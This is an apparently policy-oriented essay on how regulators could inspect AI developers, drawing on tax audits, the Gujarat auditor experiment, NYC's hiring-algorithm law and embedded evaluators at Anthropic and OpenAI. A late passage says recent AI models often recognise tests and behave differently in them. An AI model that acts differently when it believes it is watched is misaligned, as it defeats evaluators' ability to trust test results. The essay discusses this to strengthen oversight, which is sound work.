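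Inspecting the developers that report the most incidents, as many regulators would be tempted to do, would encourage developers to look less hard for problems. A high count of minor incidents can be a sign of honesty, though a single serious incident may well justify an inspection.

Some ways of gaming the risk score also cost the developer more than others. Moving work away from a cloud company may require building a data centre, while changing the official end date of training costs almost nothing. A mismatch with someone else's records therefore deserves more weight than a date the developer chooses for itself. The regulator can publish its list of signs but keep the weights secret, much as the IRS does with its DIF formula. Secrecy gives less protection in a small industry, where lawyers can share information about who was inspected and why. The lottery helps because a developer can't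 reduce its chance of selection by changing what it reports.

### Size thresholds and the companies just below them

The simplest score is a size threshold, with close supervision above it and little below. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates and rules are the same above and below the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that companies cluster just below €6 million to avoid the unit.

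In their 2015 draft, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez put the average reduction in reported revenue at €94,000, or about 1.6%. Companies that did move below the line reduced their reported revenue by an estimated 4.6% to 8.7%. The companies' spending on materials and wages suggests that at least some of them hid sales, because it didn't fit a drop in production. The clustering was stronger among companies that sell mainly to other businesses than among retailers and restaurants. Sales to businesses leave more invoices for the extra auditors to trace, so those companies had more reason to avoid the unit.

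AI laws rely on similar thresholds, such as 10<sup>25</sup> training operations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in California. A developer planning a training run of 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could get below the Californian limit by cutting 7.4%, which is within the range of the Spanish reductions. The model would probably be only slightly worse. A developer that wants to lead the field and plans to use ten times the limit can't do this, so avoidance should be most common among second-tier companies.

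A developer might also stay under the threshold on paper by leaving some stages of training out of the total, or by using a low estimate of how hard its chips worked. A cloud company's records are too imprecise to settle such cases. But some models just below the threshold will belong to companies that never thought about it. Spain has enough companies for researchers to see an unnatural cluster just below its tax threshold, but so few AI models will be near the limit that a regulator has to look at each one.

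The Spanish draft recommends extending close monitoring to smaller companies, which would catch more of them but also move the cluster of companies to just below the new threshold. A regulator can reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold by making the chance of inspection rise gradually. For instance, a developer's annual chance of inspection could be 3% at half the threshold, 8% at 90% of it and 10% just above it. Cutting a training run by 7% would then hardly change that chance. Some legal duties would still start at the threshold, and the regulator may need new powers to inspect companies below it.

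### How to divide the inspections

An inspectorate with 30 developers and ten close inspections a year could reasonably start by choosing three developers by lottery and seven by risk score and inspectors' nominations. It should hold the lottery first and draw from the full list each year, so that a company inspected last year can be drawn again. Every developer then has at least a 10% chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. All 30 developers also send in their logs for the annual sample of 50 decisions, whether or not they get a close inspection. During a close inspection, inspectors could randomly select half of the items they check and choose the rest themselves.

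No study establishes the right number of lottery places. A small random sample was enough in the Stanford simulation, but that model could learn from hundreds of audits a year. An inspectorate with an untested list of warning signs should rely on it less, so the suggested lottery share is nearly a third. If inspections chosen by score find a serious violation half the time and lottery inspections one time in six, three lottery places mean finding about one fewer serious violation each year. That loss seems acceptable while nobody knows whether the score works.

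EU law may not allow the AI Office to choose which models to evaluate by lottery, because a random draw is not among the grounds for evaluation in Article 92. But the Office can request information much more freely under Article 91, so it could use the lottery to choose which developers receive a detailed request, and then evaluate a model if the answers leave real doubt.

The inspectorate could use the annual samples to decide whether to change the split. Suppose that 5% of randomly drawn decisions break the rules, compared with 15% of those picked using the score. The score would then be clearly useful, and the inspectorate could cut the lottery to one or two places. If the rates are about the same, the score adds nothing, and its places should go to the lottery until someone finds better warning signs. Comparing whole developers would take much longer, since three lottery inspections a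 year produce only nine results in three years.

Some events justify changing the inspection plan before the statistics show a need. If a lottery inspection finds a serious violation at a developer with a low score, the inspectorate should check other low-scoring developers for the same problem. A new law or a new kind of model makes old results less relevant, so the lottery's share should rise again for a year or two. A credible report of immediate danger should lead to an inspection at once, using one of the seven places assigned by risk score. If the inspectorate uses a lottery place instead, developers will learn that it drops the lottery whenever it is busy.

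## Deciding who inspects and who pays them

Tax authorities send their own officials, and taxpayers can't choose which one comes. AI developers, by contrast, have picked the outside bodies that did most of the close checks of their models so far. An inspector who depends on the developer may find a violation and leave it out of the report, which weakens deterrence as much as missing it would. If inspectors notice 60% of violations but report only half of those, the finding rate is 30%.

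### Four kinds of inspector

A regulator can send its own staff, license private auditors, use outside evaluators who work in the developer's offices, or rely on the developer's internal audit team.

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | No income from the developer, though some may hope for a job there | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Whatever the law allows, even if the developer objects | Limited by confidentiality rules |
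| Licensed private auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can pay market salaries | Depends on the licence or contract | Depends on the licence or contract |
| Evaluators inside the company | Need the developer's permission, even if they take no fee | Often high | Can be close to an employee's, but the developer can narrow it | Subject to the developer's redactions |
| Internal audit team | Employees of the developer | Know the systems best | Widest | Usually none |

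The same specialist can fall into more than one row, depending on who hires them. Outside experts work for the Commission when the AI Office appoints them to evaluate a model, but they would work for the developer if it had hired them.

### The White House accord

The main American commitment to outside checks is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and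 make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is meant to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

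The developer chooses the auditor and, unless the two agree otherwise, pays the auditor and decides what to publish. A bad report goes to the board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company can ignore the report without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

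In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. The six team members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions.

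METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows how much the redactions matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe the important evidence they had to leave out. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

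METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that takes no fee can evidently contradict the company it evaluates, though it can't make the company act.

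In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to turn down the audit. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that the two are not too close, but the criticism about authority has no good answer.

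In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The nonprofit research lab Transluce set out its terms for assessing OpenAI's tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well those tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models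 that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have prevented incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A public report that covers only released models could leave out this kind of problem.

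Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the arrangement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep Apollo from reporting that a team rushed a safety test, because an employee's account may be the only evidence.

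Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but it is harder for an assessor to stay independent of a client that might later buy it.

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which makes its research valuable and probably helps it attract donations and staff. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time without having to dispute it.

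### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed official certification and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment at 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

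The researchers left the auditing system unchanged for 240 factories. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors.

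Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The state regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than what many factories had been paying, and some auditors may have done better work because they could afford to.

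A simple condition shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a bad report lowers an auditor's chance of keeping a client by k, the client's future business is worth V, and careful work costs e more than careless work. The state rechecks a share b of all reports. A recheck exposes a false report with probability s, and the auditor then loses L, perhaps through a fine or the loss of a licence. An auditor that cares only about money does honest work when:

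b × s × L ≥ k × V + e

For example, future business might be worth €2 million, an unfavourable report might halve the chance of keeping it, and careful work might cost an extra €300,000. The right-hand side is then €1.3 million. If the state rechecks a fifth of reports and exposes 80% of the false ones it checks, L has to be at least €8.1 million. Random assignment reduces k to zero, because the auditor's findings no longer affect who gets the next job, and the minimum L falls to €1.9 million. Without rechecks, however, even a randomly assigned auditor earns more by being careless.

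These results are harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, a second engineer can measure the dust in a chimney, but many findings about AI models are matters of judgement. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Second, the Gujarat regulator could shut a factory down, so an honest but unfavourable report was a real threat. Honest reports may change much less at an AI developer if they lead only to a board discussion.

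### Paying tax inspectors by results

State inspectors have their own temptations, and performance pay can make those temptations worse. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) randomly assigned 482 local property tax units in Punjab, Pakistan, to one of three bonus schemes or a comparison group. In the simplest scheme, officials received 20% to 40% of the revenue they collected above a benchmark. The second scheme also took account of accurate assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction, and the third also took account of a wider judgement of performance.

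After two years, revenue was about 10% higher in units with a bonus than in the comparison group. The scheme that rewarded only revenue raised it the most, by about 14%, and taxpayers were hardly less satisfied than under the other two schemes. But the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that officials began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax and instead reported higher bribes. Officials who could earn a bonus gave up more by undertaxing a property, so they could demand a larger bribe for doing it.

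A large AI developer is more likely to sway an inspector with a job offer than with cash. Many employees, journalists and shareholders might find out about a bribe, while a job offer is legal and may be worth several times the inspector's salary. If inspectors also earned a bonus for each violation, they would have a reason to report many trivial ones, and more leverage in any private deal. Since 1998, US law has barred the IRS from using tax enforcement results to evaluate its employees. An AI inspectorate should likewise pay fixed salaries and judge inspectors on whether their findings hold up when a colleague repeats the work.

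### Skill, speed and salaries

The first argument for hired auditors is that few people have the skill to test an advanced model well, and AI companies pay them far more than most governments do. Private bodies can also start quickly. METR had staff at Anthropic in August 2026 and published its assessment in November, before the AI Office had announced any model evaluation.

Developers may also be more open with people they trust. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its risk report and much other internal data without any legal order, whereas a state inspector might face a team of lawyers. But the developer can end this openness whenever it wants. A regulator can welcome voluntary evaluations and use their results, as long as it doesn't count them as inspections.

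Skill and speed are good reasons to use private experts, but not to let the developer choose them. A regulator with low salary scales can still pay contractors market rates. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work. The same effort at each of 30 developers once a year would occupy about 18 people. If each person cost €400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be €7.2 million, or €240,000 per developer. That is trivial for a company with €20 billion in turnover, but not for a start-up.

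Much of the commentary on this question comes from organisations with business at stake, so claims that private auditors can replace state inspectors deserve more suspicion when private auditors make them. Audit and consulting firms that recommend independent assurance also sell it, and the consulting firm Accenture is already one of Anthropic's evaluators. Apollo argues that embedded evaluators are necessary and works as one itself. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work at the time, but her point about repeatable tests agrees with the evidence from Gujarat.

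### Licensing private auditors

Some legislators would give private auditors an official role. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft for the US Congress dated 2 June 2026 that has no legal force, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law that year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits.

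Licensing can require minimum skills and forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they check. It also gives auditors something valuable to lose, which raises L. But Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and their reports omitted most of the factories' violations. If developers can choose among licensed auditors, the lenient ones will attract more clients, especially if their certificates also shield developers from lawsuits. Licensing is therefore most useful for drawing up the list from which the regulator assigns auditors.

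### Rules for assignment, payment and publication

The regulator should assign the auditor by lottery, after excluding any organisation that owns shares in the developer, has recent contracts with it or employs people who have just left it. Few organisations can evaluate advanced models, so the lottery may include only three or four. A developer should be able to object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but the regulator should decide whether to accept the objection. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all reasonable grounds, but OpenAI itself decides whether its objections are valid.

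Developers should pay into a common fund in proportion to their turnover, so that start-ups pay little. From this fund, the regulator pays each auditor a fixed fee that covers the cost of careful work and doesn't depend on the result. Once the regulator has rechecked enough audits to measure accuracy, it can reward auditors for it, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A small state team should repeat part of every auditor's work. A small random sample is enough, as it was in Gujarat, where the engineers repeated only some of the measurements. If a tenth of an auditor's 200 test results are false, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one false result. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run a test several times before it accuses anyone. For matters of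 judgement, the regulator can give the same evidence to a second auditor who hasn't seen the first one's conclusions.

Rotation helps, but only alongside the other rules. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply large international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false readings, and a new team needs weeks to learn how a developer works. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while ensuring that nobody stays longer than three years. Inspectors should also have to wait a year or two before taking a job at a developer they have inspected, and the inspectorate may have to pay them more to accept this.

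The regulator should receive the full report, including results for internal models, at the same time as the developer. The developer can propose cuts to the public version, but the regulator should approve each one, and the published report should state whether any conclusion depends on the cut material. When an auditor reports a serious violation, the regulator should have to decide within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, whether to open a case, and publish its reasons if it decides not to.

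## Making an inspection find the violations that exist

An inspector who is free to report all violations still has to find them. The probability of detecting a violation, q × d, is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the share of violations that an inspection finds, so doubling that share deters as much as doubling the number of inspections. A regulator that inspects half of all developers and finds 40% of their violations detects 20% of violations overall. It could raise that to 40% by inspecting every developer, or by finding 80% of the violations at the half it already inspects.

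A low finding rate also limits what more inspections can achieve. If inspections find only 30% of violations, a regulator that inspects every developer every year detects only 30%, less than the third needed in the €200 million example. A low finding rate also makes a clean result weaker evidence of compliance. If three developers in ten break a rule and inspections find 40% of violations, a developer that passes still has about a 20% chance of being a violator. With a finding rate of 90%, that chance would be 4%.

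### How tax researchers estimate what auditors miss

In 1976 the IRS came close to measuring undetected evasion directly. It ran random audits in which examiners worked without the forms that employers and banks send in, then compared the forms with what the examiners had found. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the examiners missed $2.28 of the income on these forms for every dollar they detected, so they found about 30% of it. For years afterwards, the IRS typically multiplied the income that examiners found without such forms by 3.28. This assumed that income that doesn't appear on any form is no harder to find than income on a form the examiner hasn't seen, which is probably too optimistic.

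In 1991, the economist Jonathan Feinstein published a more general method that compares examiners with each other. It treats each audit result as the true amount of unreported income multiplied by the share that the examiner tends to find. If one examiner finds an average of €1,000 per return and another finds €400 on similar returns, the difference must come from the examiners. If the better one finds everything, the other finds 40%, and they find 70% on average.

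The method assumes that examiners receive their cases more or less at random and that the best examiners find everything. If cases are not assigned randomly, the examiner with the higher average may have had less compliant taxpayers. And if the better examiner in the example finds only half of what is there, the true amount is €2,000 per return and the other examiner finds 20% of it.

When the IRS first used the method, for tax year 2001, it multiplied what examiners found in face-to-face audits by between 2.0 and 4.2. The multiplier was lowest for wages, interest and other visible income on simple returns, and highest for income such as rents on the same returns. These multipliers imply that examiners found about 50% and 24% of the unreported income in those two categories. For 2008–2013, the method implies that Americans failed to report 10.7% of their income and that examiners found a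 little over a third of this. The uncertainty is hard to judge because, as GAO notes, the IRS publishes no margin of error for its tax gap estimates.

### Evasion that even the best examiners missed

Comparing examiners can't reveal evasion that none of them finds. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) argued in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that random audits miss much of what the richest Americans hide, because the audits seldom reach foreign accounts or the books of private businesses. Their revised paper (2025) sets out the evidence in more detail.

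In random audits of 105,167 taxpayers, pooled across 2006–2013, examiners found that people at most income levels had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, but the top 0.01% had failed to report only 0.6%. The random audits understated how much tax this top group failed to pay, so the very richest looked more honest than they were. The IRS's targeted audits, which reached 17% of the group each year, recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group was honest, that is at least 1.2% of the tax the group owed, while the random audits had put the figure below 0.05%.

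After the US government began a crackdown in 2008, tens of thousands of Americans disclosed accounts in tax havens. The IRS had already randomly audited 187 of them, and its examiners had noticed an undeclared account in fewer than five cases. Examiners only began checking specifically for foreign accounts in tax year 2009, and even then they noticed undeclared accounts in fewer than five of 41 cases. The samples are small, and anyone an audit had already caught would not appear among the later disclosures, so the true detection rate was somewhat higher, though still very low.

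Many rich Americans also own partnerships or S corporations, businesses whose profits are taxed on the owners' returns. Examiners usually checked whether the owner had copied the business's figures correctly, not whether those figures were true. They found about 5% of this income unreported. When the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% unreported.

Economists disagree about how much income the top 1% hide in total. The 2021 draft put unreported income at more than 20% of their true income, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that audits had missed. The revision's central estimate is 17%, including slightly under 5 points from such evasion. Gerald Auten and David Splinter attribute about 18% of all unreported income to the top 1% and argue that audit data support this. Reck, Risch and Zucman, who worked on both versions of the paper,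 maintain that random audits substantially understate evasion at the top. The revision puts the top 1%'s share of all unreported income at 22% to 39%, depending on the assumptions. The range is wide because nobody has thoroughly audited a random sample of the richest people together with their businesses and foreign accounts. The evidence that audits failed to find foreign accounts is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the total.

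To solve this problem, examiners needed different information, not more skill. Guyton and colleagues describe the "John Doe" summons, a court order for records about taxpayers whose names the IRS doesn't yet know, as one of the most effective tools of the crackdown. An AI inspector who reads only what the developer's compliance team has prepared is in the same position as an examiner who sees only the owner's return.

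The paper also explains why concealment should be most common among those with the most at stake. Hiding evasion well has a fixed cost, such as lawyers and a shell company, which hardly matters to a very rich person. In the terms of the deterrence condition, paying an amount K to lower the detection probability from p to p₁ is worthwhile when:

(p − p₁) × (F + rg) > K

Cutting the detection probability from 40% to 10% is worth up to €180 million to the developer with €20 billion in turnover, which faces a maximum fine of €600 million and can keep its gain. It is worth at most €4.5 million to a start-up whose fine can't exceed €15 million. A large developer could therefore justify spending more on precautions, such as moving sensitive decisions from written messages to phone calls or splitting a project so that few people see all of it. Inspecting it more often with the same shallow checks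 would only make these precautions more valuable.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The closest AI example of shallow checking comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for race and sex bias. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

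In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144. The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

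If all 17 were real and included the one the city had found, the city found at most 6% of the violations. Some may be mistaken, since the department has declined to investigate them all fully and says it sees no evidence of widespread violations. But even if half were mistaken, the city would have found only about one in eight. Both accounts come from firms that sell compliance services to employers and so have an interest in making enforcement sound threatening, but they agree on these figures.

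The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office in these reviews, so it could have improved them partly with resources the city already had. Complaints could not make up for poor reviews, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and the changes it accepted included interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains.

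All 32 companies had at least posted an audit, but most employers had not. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The students could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool at all, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies only if the tool's output carries enough weight in the decision, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them has to have it audited.

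The posted results may also be unrepresentative. In nearly all of them, the less-selected groups succeeded at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, a common threshold for spotting discrimination. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them to avoid discrimination lawsuits. Auditors also often had limited access, because employers usually rent the software and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's code or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let each auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

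An AI inspector can avoid the problem of null compliance by starting with a complete list of the developer's models, including any the developer says the law doesn't cover and its reasons for saying so. Without this list, a developer that skips the tests for a new model by treating a major update as a minor one would look the same as a developer that has released nothing new.

### Checks that the inspected can predict

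Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the inspected party knows when it will be taken. Under the US Clean Air Act, many stations have measured particulate pollution on only one day in six, following a published calendar. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) compared satellite readings and found that pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The difference was larger in places at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to bring the readings down. The average effect is small, perhaps because a city can't switch off its pollution for a day, but software can change its behaviour at once.

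In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and its steering wheel hardly moves, and the software used such signs to decide when to turn the emission controls fully on. Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by measuring emissions from cars as they drove on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because they almost never detected this violation.

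*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a compliance figure in each of 12 periods. In one set-up, the auditor checks four periods and the firm knows which. The firm reports honestly in those four and overstates its figure by five percentage points in the other eight, so the auditor never sees a discrepancy. When the auditor chose the periods at random and kept them secret, it no longer missed every discrepancy. The researchers programmed the firm to cheat, so the simulation tests audit rules and doesn't show how often real firms would behave this way.

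In the simulation, firms can also hide an exaggeration by reporting on fewer cases. If a firm reports a rate of 40% based on 1,000 cases, sampling error alone could explain a discrepancy of about 3 percentage points, so an exaggeration of 5 points stands out. With only 100 cases, sampling error could explain nearly 10 points, and the same exaggeration passes. A minimum of 500 cases lowers that margin to 4.3 points, which is small enough for the exaggeration to stand out. An AI regulator should therefore set a minimum number of runs for each safety test. Otherwise, a developer could hide a bad result within sampling error by running the test fewer times.

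### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation.

| Level | Access and reliance on the developer | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer, and mainly covers a particular system | Yes, the best of current practice |
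| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet |

The proposed access includes the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they acknowledge that the two highest levels need research before anyone can offer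 them.

An AAL-1 audit is likely to find honest mistakes and missing work, but a developer can hide something by leaving it out of the material it supplies. A state inspector can go further without any new technology. Under the EU Act, the Commission can request access to source code and fine a developer for a misleading answer, which no hired auditor can do. METR's access to interviews and internal data at Anthropic went some way towards AAL-2, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

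The levels describe how much access and effort an audit involves. Nobody has measured what share of violations an audit at any level would find, so a regulator that requires AAL-2 still doesn't know its d.

### Checking that a model was tested before release

Suppose a developer says that before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks. An inspector should first establish which version the developer tested. This can be checked with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. If the tested and released versions have different fingerprints, the inspector asks what changed and which tests the developer repeated.

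The computer logs show when each test started and ended, and how many times the developer ran it. A developer could run a test eight times and publish only the most reassuring result without writing anything false in its report. The inspector should therefore compare the full list of runs with the published ones and ask about every missing run. Logs that the developer also uses for billing or for allocating chips are more trustworthy than a log kept for inspectors, because falsifying them would disrupt other work.

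An inspector can use the raw results to check whether a score supports the report's conclusion. Suppose the model solved 5 of 100 hacking tasks, which suggests low ability. If 60 of the attempts failed because the test software crashed, the model solved 5 of the 40 that ran properly, or 12.5%. The inspector can find this only by reading individual attempts. The test may also have been too easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming those the company chose.

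Interviews can reveal pressure and omissions that the logs don't record. A manager who presents the results may not know that someone cut the test short, so the inspector should speak separately to the people who ran it. The inspector should ask each of them the same factual questions, such as when the test ended, what they would have done with another two weeks, and who could have delayed the release. If the answers conflict, the inspector knows which records to request next.

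The inspector can then rerun part of the test on the stored version. Suppose the developer reported that the model succeeded in 12% of 500 attempts, and the inspector finds that it succeeds in 20% of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred comparisons, so the developer has to explain it. The cause may be innocent, such as a difference in the tools the model could use. A rerun that matches the original confirms the reported number, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one.

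Finally, the inspector should find out when employees first used the model. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and harm can occur without any public release. Access records show the date of first use, how many people or automated systems had access, and what the model could do on the company's network. If internal use began in March and testing in May, the company can truthfully say it tested the model "before release", even though employees used it for two months before testing began. An inspector who tests only the public model would miss those two months, and would be making the same mistake as the examiners who never opened the business's books.

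Recent AI models often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted more on the road. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, but an AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, so its developer may be as mistaken as the inspector. Inspectors need an equivalent of the road test, such as comparing the model's conduct in tests with a privacy-protected sample of its real work. They can also build tests from real tasks, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. If the model behaves clearly worse in real use, the inspector should give the test score little weight.

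A finding also applies only to the model and safeguards that the inspector saw. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An inspection report could list the changes that would invalidate it, such as new training or access to new tools, and the developer could be required to notify the regulator of each one.

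### Measuring the finding rate

A regulator can estimate its own finding rate by sending two teams to inspect the same material separately. Suppose Team A finds 12 violations and Team B finds 10, and six of these appear on both lists. Team A found six of Team B's ten, so its finding rate is about 60%. Team B found six of Team A's twelve, or 50%. If Team A's 12 violations are 60% of the total, there are about 20. In general, when the teams find n₁ and n₂ violations and have m in common, the estimated total is:

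N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In this example, the teams found 16 different violations between them, so about four remain undiscovered. But six out of ten is a small sample, so Team A's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the regulator combined results from many inspections until Team B had found 100 violations and Team A had found 60 of those, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. The small state team that repeats part of each hired auditor's work could supply these figures at little extra cost.

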